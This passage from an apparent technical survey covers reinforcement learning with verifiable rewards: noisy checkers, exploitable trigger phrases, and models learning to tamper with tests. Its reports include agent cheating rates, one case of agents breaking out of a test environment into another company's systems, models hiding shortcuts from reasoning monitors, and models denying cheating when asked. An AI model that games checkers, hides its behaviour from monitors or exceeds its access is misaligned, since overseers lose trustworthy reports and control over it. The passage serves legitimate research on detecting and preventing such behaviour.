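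The result also holds only on average. About 38% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one accepted attempt, but only 8% contain a correct one. So in most groups that affect the policy, the checker rewards only wrong solutions. The effects of these rewards cancel over many updates if the checker accepts different wrong solutions each time. If it always accepted the same recognizable 5% of wrong solutions, those would earn 1 while correct ones earned 0.8, and the policy could learn to produce those wrong solutions even though $J$ would still be 0.75.

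Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate," meaning that as long as $J$ is positive, random errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. This applies only without a KL penalty. With one, the policy settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a smaller $J$ means lower final accuracy.

### Experiments with flipped marks

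To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed some of the marks. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
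| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction around $J=0$, as the theory predicts. They can't confirm that noise only slows learning, without changing the final result, when $J>0$, because training stopped after two passes through the problems, before the noisy runs had a chance to catch up.

The two runs with $J=0.3$ ended differently, and $\sigma$ may explain why. At a success rate of 12.8%, the advantage gap is 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. The model should therefore learn more than twice as fast at first with false negatives as with false positives. The paper instead explains the difference using its formulas for the last stage of learning, but those predict the opposite order.

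*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied training with the marks reversed on some questions, so that every correct answer to those questions counted as wrong and every wrong one as correct. Gupta and Joshi report the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B's score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the marks were right. With 50% reversed, $J$ is zero and the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower progress. The theory describes the average update, and real updates vary around it. A possible explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B handles this variation badly and fails before the average has had time to take effect.

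The Qwen result may also look better than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards, with $J=0$, raised the MATH-500 score of the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), gains from noisy or random rewards do not carry over to Llama or OLMo models. One suspected reason is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%.

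Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why reversing whole groups does so little damage. If every pass in a group becomes a failure and every failure a pass, each advantage keeps its size but changes sign. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A .$$

At $p=0.1$ the signal keeps 80% of its strength, and it points the right way until $p$ reaches one half.

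They tested this by training Qwen3 8B on the Python problems in MBPP. With correct marks, performance, measured mainly by the share of tests passed, was 89.0%. Reversing the marks in up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points. At 40%, it dropped substantially. The small losses are uncertain. At 20%, for instance, the results are compatible with a range from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

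Errors within a group did more harm at the same rate. With 10% of the marks wrong, the final scores were:

| What was reversed | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% |
| Whole groups | 88.3% |
| Single attempts | 86.3% |
| Single test results | 85.2% |

Groups whose attempts all fail help explain the difference. Reversing every result in such a group turns eight failures into eight passes, so every advantage is still zero. Reversing only one result gives that wrong attempt an advantage of +2.65. At a 10% error rate, individual reversals produce mixed results in 57% of groups of eight that would otherwise be unanimous. The evidence is still thin, because the last two rows are based on two runs each.

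### Errors that repeat

Real checkers' errors are rarely random. If the answer key for a question is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer each time the question comes up, so FNR is 1 and $J$ equals −FPR on that question. Training can then reward only wrong answers to it, even if $J$ is high for the training set as a whole.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a set of supposedly wrong answers that earlier researchers had collected from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used as answer keys in training. After checking with GPT-5 models and by hand, they removed 16.4% of the set, mostly because the answers were correct. This helps explain why the earlier researchers had found training on "100% wrong" answers surprisingly harmless.

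With the cleaned set, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew. Compared with training on correct keys, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points lower with 100%. Training entirely on wrong keys worked no better than rewarding any boxed answer. The model received much more reward with these keys than with correct ones because they matched mistakes it already tended to make. Several proposed improvements to GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO, did not help when half the keys were wrong.

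Zhu and Kang found similar damage from ordinary human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a set of questions with matching database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. When a fixed rule compares outputs with reference answers, errors in those answers limit how well it works.

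Weak software tests also make the same mistakes every time, but they did much less harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained two copies of a small Qwen programming model on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 stricter tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison five times, with 400 updates per run.

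The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the model trained on them did only 0.2 points worse on new problems, and the statistical analysis made a loss of more than 0.75 points unlikely. About half of the programs that passed only the weak tests were wrong. But such programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model had already written the same kinds of wrong programs. Zhang concludes that the model was probably not learning to exploit the tests.

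Unlike a wrong answer key, weak tests normally still accept correct programs. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so training does not favor it. The errors that the tests miss also vary from task to task, so there is no single trick to learn. Two other small models gave similar results, but all three had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the results might differ for a stronger model or a longer run.

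These studies seem to disagree about whether errors matter, but in their survey of work published up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict disappears once the kinds of error are distinguished. Random errors mostly slow learning, and repeated errors that the policy cannot trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. The survey links sudden collapse mainly to errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

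This makes a checker's overall error rate a rough guide at best. In one study the survey cites, judges at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. But researchers usually measure accuracy on a fixed set of outputs, and the policy's outputs change during training. The evidence also covers a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The Llama collapse is one of the few results from outside that family.

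## When the model learns to trigger the checker's mistakes

Suppose a checker accepts any attempt that contains a certain phrase, even if the answer is wrong. The policy uses the phrase in 5% of its attempts, and 20% of its other attempts are correct. The average reward is then $0.05+0.95\times0.20=0.24$. Attempts with the phrase score 0.76 above this average and the others average 0.04 below it, so training makes the phrase more common.

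Random errors have no such trigger for the policy to learn. Here the false-positive rate rises as the phrase spreads, although the checker never changes. A correct attempt without the phrase also earns 1, but finding the right answer takes different work on every question, while the same phrase works on all of them. Once 99% of attempts contain the phrase, it appears in all four attempts in about 96% of groups of four. Every attempt in those groups earns 1, so the model learns nothing about the problems from them.

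Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such errors spread. They divide attempts into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the checker never rejects a correct attempt. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the average log-probability gradients of the three groups, and let $q$ be the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. If training follows the exact gradient, $q$ grows when

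$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0 .$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct attempts over rejected ones favor accepted errors even more. It can also be negative, which may stop the growth. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so errors that have already spread make it easier for more to spread.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

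In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one known error to a checker that was otherwise always right, which let them compare the reward with the true accuracy throughout training. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
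|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The 85.6% and 0.6% are the final results of two separate runs that both started at 20.6%. The "python" run is the one that fell to 0.6%. Even with 16 attempts per question, the "python" model solved only 4% of the questions, compared with 86% for the untrained model.

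The two words did such different damage because they appear in different kinds of answer. "Certainly" usually opens a worked solution, and the solutions the model learned to write after it were mostly correct. "python" introduces an answer written as code. The model couldn't run code, so it learned to write a program and then invent the result, such as −33.0534 for the sum above, when the correct value is 79.637.

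Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They scored attempts with the correct checker, calculated each attempt's advantage, and averaged it over the attempts that contained the trigger. A positive value means that these attempts are correct more often than average. They then ran the experiment with 51 three-word phrases, one per run, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's attempts. Four of the runs show the pattern:

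| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread, and accuracy leveled off too early. A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage died out and did little harm. A likely reason is that at a frequency of 5.9%, only about 22% of groups of four contain the phrase, compared with about 42% at a frequency of 12.8%. In groups without the phrase, training favors correct attempts, which tend not to contain it.

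Gupta and Joshi summarize the rule by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't multiply them, and these four runs don't fit a product. The product is only twice as large for "reason step by" as for "let me verify" (−0.017 against −0.008), yet one run ended at 2% and the other at 89%. Instead, there seems to be a threshold above which a harmful phrase takes over and below which it disappears.

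A trigger also has to work reliably enough for models to exploit it. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. That may be because once a model gets more than half of the answers right, it receives more reward for doing the arithmetic than for using the trigger.

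The checker's error rate before training would not have predicted these results. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, leaving only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The checker made fewer mistakes, but the models did worse, probably because the one-sided errors trained them to overestimate or underestimate. An error that harms one model can also be harmless for another. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it.

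Language models used as judges also have one-word triggers. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a policy trained against such a judge ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

### Lists instead of rules

Some exploitable errors come from what a checker doesn't test. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic tasks in which a model sees descriptions of trains and has to find the rule that determines which ones go east. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train, so it also accepts "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which lists the examples instead of stating a rule.

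Renaming the trains exposes this shortcut. The rule about red cars still works if train 0 becomes train 7, but the list doesn't. On 368 of 1,000 tasks, including 184 of the 250 hardest, GPT-5 nano gave an answer that passed the original check but failed the renamed one. GPT-5 did so on four tasks. GPT-5 mini never did at its lowest reasoning effort, but did on 32 tasks at medium effort and more than 80 at the highest. Some answers looked like rules but were actually lists, because they referred to particular cars by name.

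GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never took the shortcut, even though they failed most of the hard tasks. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The OLMo models give better evidence because their training is openly documented. OLMo-3 32B never took the shortcut, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning of the same kind, took it 13 times.

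To test the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward and the score on renamed trains rose together until about update 250. After that, the reward kept rising while the score on renamed trains leveled off, and by update 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With a stricter checker, also fixed, that had renaming built in, the gap stayed near zero, which shows that the original checker caused the problem.

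### Cheating learned from examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models the chance to tamper with the test itself. The task is to reach a target number using the numbers provided, such as 26 from 3, 5 and 7 ($3\times7+5$). The model writes its solution in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. Its reward depends mainly on whether the test passes. The researchers separately recorded whether the arithmetic solved the original problem.

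Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then added a common step beforehand, training the models to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All had passed the test, but o4-mini had cheated in about 190 of them (1.2%). After this step, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, began cheating within about 100 updates. At the peak, they cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts, and solved fewer problems properly as the cheating spread. Llama-3.1-8B still didn't cheat.

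This fits the arithmetic experiment, where a trigger came to dominate only if it was common enough at the start. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated them, disabled the test, while a smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat on its own changed the target to a number it could reach.

The behavior carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models problems from HumanEval with some of the tests visible. Some programs passed these tests by cheating, typically by returning the expected outputs directly. Among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages. A language model judged which programs cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

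### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
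| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It also mentions a case outside such tests, in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

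Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a checker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates describe how models behave after all their training, so they can't show how much of the cheating outcome-based training caused.

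Other tests found more cheating, though on different tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises. They passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating (for example, by looking up a published solution). Strict warnings lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but raised it in four models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. UK AISI, the institute that ran the test, used a language model to search the records for cheating and treats the counts as minimums because the search may have missed some cases.

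### Penalties can teach concealment

Developers can penalize cheating during training, but the result depends on what they apply the penalty to. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop didn't mean that it took fewer shortcuts.

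The penalty could also be exploited. A model can avoid it by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it in its reasoning, and both earn the same reward. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Concealment also makes cheating harder to detect, because monitors like the one UK AISI used read the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

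Khalifa and colleagues based their penalty on what the model did. In their task, a model can cheat only by changing files in ways that a simple comparison detects. With the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating fell below 20% of attempts, and the share of problems it properly solved kept rising. Telling the model not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but it then solved only about 40% of problems, or none when the wording was stricter. Removing the 1.2% of examples that were bad before the imitation stage worked best, keeping cheating near zero while the model solved about 78% of problems. This was possible only because the researchers could check the arithmetic exactly.

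### Repairs, trusted checks and audits

Developers can look for errors in the checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes running many test inputs through the checker to find outputs that it wrongly accepts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of outputs and measure how often a checker rates the worse one higher. In their task, a model had to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request. One checker tested only whether the stated reasons were enough to settle the decision, so it could not detect irrelevant ones. It rated the worse explanation higher in 21% of comparisons. When they trained a model with this checker, the model padded its explanations with irrelevant reasons. Its score from the checker reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The comparisons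 had predicted the kind of failure, but across repeated experiments they did not reliably predict its severity.

Repairing the errors found in this way can help a lot. Gupta and Joshi report these effects:

- In Zhang's programming tasks, repairing the 18 weakest sets of tests removed about half of the reward that went to wrong programs.
- Stricter graders for agents that use software tools cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.
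- Retraining a language-model judge on outputs that had fooled it reduced its average number of false positives during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented collapses. However, a new search found other outputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

The survey found only seven studies that had tested defenses against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

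If the everyday checker can't be repaired, occasional use of a better one may be enough. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with the correct one on every tenth update. This largely fixed the errors that had made accuracy level off, but the "python" run still collapsed, though more slowly. Preventing the collapse required using the correct checker on every second update. In most cases the model kept including the trigger in its answers, but alongside correct reasoning. Since the faulty checker then accepted every answer, the model learned only from the correct one.

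Moya and colleagues proved that some source of information about correctness is necessary. Two situations can have the same questions and the same checker, but in one every answer the checker accepts is correct, while in the other some are wrong. The checker gives the same marks in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record. An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers, and neither can a KL penalty.

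The proof applies to monitors whose only information about correctness is the checker's marks. Someone who can do arithmetic could spot wrong sums among the accepted ones, but their knowledge of arithmetic is additional information. Renaming the trains also adds information, because it tests a property that a real rule must have.

Moya and colleagues then tested how much of this information a model needs. They trained a small Qwen model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each question came with a hint in which only the last two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned full reward. They had first trained the model to imitate a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, so it did not have to discover copying by itself. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

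In other runs, the researchers audited some or all of the accepted answers to check whether they were really correct. Each update then included a correction that made the errors they found less likely. The researchers removed the part of the correction that would have changed the overall acceptance rate, so any probability it took from wrong answers had to go to correct ones. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. Partial audits work well when one trick accounts for most of the errors, because a small sample is enough to reveal it. Errors of many different kinds would probably need more audits.

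## Whether the training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

If the checker is sound, a rising pass@1 means more of the model's attempts are correct. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may just be more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly by comparing pass@k before and after training. Giving the base model hundreds of attempts at a problem shows which solutions it could already produce.

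### When the base model gets hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Base and trained models got the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

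With one attempt, the trained models won. With tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Updates | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
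|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the drop in pass@256 came after pass@1 had made most of its gain. The first 150 updates more than doubled pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

The trained models also solved few problems that the starting models had not. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

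Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, so the researchers checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. The base model had solved 25 GSM8K problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and it had written at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The same was true of five out of six AIME 2024 problems, excluding a seventh that was unclear.

Yue and colleagues conclude that outcome-based training helps a model find solutions it could already produce but gives it no fundamentally new ones. Imitating a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given.

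### How training can lose a solution

The update rule partly explains this result. Training makes rewarded attempts more likely, so it does not directly reinforce solutions the model never samples. Starting from a pretrained model makes the search feasible, because random text would almost never solve a problem, but it also keeps the search close to what the base model already writes.

That explains why the range of solvable problems might not grow, but not why it shrinks. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looks at problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, 92.3% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and these groups give GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the same parameters and make the policy's attempts more alike. A rare solution can become too unlikely to be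 sampled before training has rewarded it often enough.

Pass@1 can hide such a loss. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%. This clearly helps someone who gets one answer and can't check it, but it may hurt someone who can run a checker over hundreds of attempts, as OpenAI did with programs at the informatics olympiad.

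Zhou tested the explanation by replacing the usual update with a KL penalty on problems that the base model had failed in all eight trial attempts. The penalty pulled the policy back towards the base model. Averaged over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and the share of problems solved within many attempts, compared with plain GRPO. The change protects solutions that the base model already had and is not meant to find new ones.

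### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers with wrong reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by the DAPO recipe, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each solution several times.

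The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on the stricter count the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. It was small on MATH-500, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because DAPO had trained it only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

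Rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, because sound attempts then earn more on average and GRPO reinforces them. Similarly, training can work despite random checker errors as long as good attempts pass more often than bad ones. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise within the first updates, but progress was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but many of its solutions were still flawed.

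The judge is the weak point of this study. In 1,024 attempts, a base model may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning many times, and the problem counts as solved if the judge accepts just one of those solutions. A judge that accepted 1% of them would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one out of a hundred such solutions. The researchers therefore also tried requiring every repeated judgment to be favorable, and the trained model still scored high. Hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that guessing matters less, but they covered only a few AIME problems and a smaller model.

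Wen and colleagues report, in the version of their paper published in 2026, that training widened the range of solvable problems in programming too. This finding contradicts Yue and colleagues more directly, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

### Is pass@256 a fair test?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 is biased against this kind of training. Suppose one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds. The estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is

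$$1-(7/8)^{256}\approx 1-10^{-15}.$$

When a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100%. More training on the problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the policy on a few solutions. Most updates go to problems like this, so training can lower pass@256 much more than it can raise it. The estimate is rough, because a model with a much lower success rate could also solve one in eight by luck.

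The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the set). Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues' table shows the same pattern of early gains and late losses.

During the run, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance could explain some of these changes. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so a second set of attempts by the unchanged base model would also produce some "new" solutions.

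A second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, is easier to interpret. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Under GRPO, which subtracts the average reward, these failures would have had no effect. The researchers instead gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, which made the sampled wrong attempts less likely and other answers, including correct solutions, more likely.

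They then built a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model solves in at least half of its attempts.

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| New method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The new method has slightly lower pass@1 but avoids the loss at 256 attempts. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its pass@256 figures correspond to 16, 14 and 19 solved problems. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) also reports higher pass@256 at about the same single-attempt accuracy, using a method that looks for parameter settings where small changes hardly affect the reward. The decline therefore seems to depend on how developers train the model, rather than follow inevitably from rewarding outcomes.

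### More problems solved, but not always by new methods

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes in newer models. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and then allowed 1,024 attempts per test problem. On mathematics tests, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) mostly fell. But on BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage rose from 34% to 51%.

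A language model also sorted the Qwen solutions by method. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained solutions used binary search.

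A base model may be able to use a method that doesn't appear in 16 attempts. If it uses the method 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 will show it. Cheng and colleagues also proved that training can raise pass@1024 just by making a rare but valid method more common. Wider coverage alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a new way to reason.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for signs of such learning inside OLMo-2-1B at 13 saved stages of its reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128. They also planted arithmetic errors in solutions and trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to detect them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and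 0.84 throughout. Another probe could tell early stages from late ones using activity at the final answer, but could barely do so using activity at the reasoning steps.

Bangera and Gupta conclude that the training changed the model's outputs but not its underlying reasoning. Their evidence is narrow because it covers only the detection of three kinds of planted error, and a model could reason better in other ways. They also first examined the model 200 updates into the training, so they did not compare the trained model with its starting point.

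### Gains from random marks

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported the random-reward result that complicated the studies of noisy checkers in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but marked each attempt right or wrong at random. Its MATH-500 score, 49.4% before training, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the marks were correct. Even rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong marks, or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, Qwen too gained clearly more from correct marks.

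Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers. It could not run the code, so it predicted the output. Of these answers, 60.9% were correct, a much higher share than among its other answers. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any further training. The same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

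When the marks were correct, the model used code more at first, then less as its answers without code became more accurate. This suggests that the model was learning mathematics as well as a preference for code.

### Three explanations

A reward decided by a coin toss contains no information about correctness, and the average advantage it produces is zero, so it is not obvious why the model should change in any consistent direction.

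Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping explains the gains from random marks. With random marks, the upward and downward pushes on a token should cancel. But at a clipping distance of 0.2, the downward pushes on a token with a probability of 0.9 stop once its probability falls to 0.72, while the upward pushes never reach their limit of 1.08 because a probability cannot exceed 1. Likely tokens therefore gain on balance, and the model does more of what it already tended to do, such as writing Python. In the main test without clipping, the gain did not appear within 650 updates. But repeated runs without clipping sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, so the test is not conclusive. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

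*Reasoning or Memorization?* instead attributes the effect to contamination, meaning that test problems were in the model's pretraining text. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the missing text for more than half of them, and it answered 53.6% of the shortened problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, it filled in none and answered 2% correctly. The researchers then trained the model on randomly generated calculations, which it cannot have memorized. Correct marks steadily improved the model, random marks did not reliably improve it, and reversed marks quickly made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random or wrong marks switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

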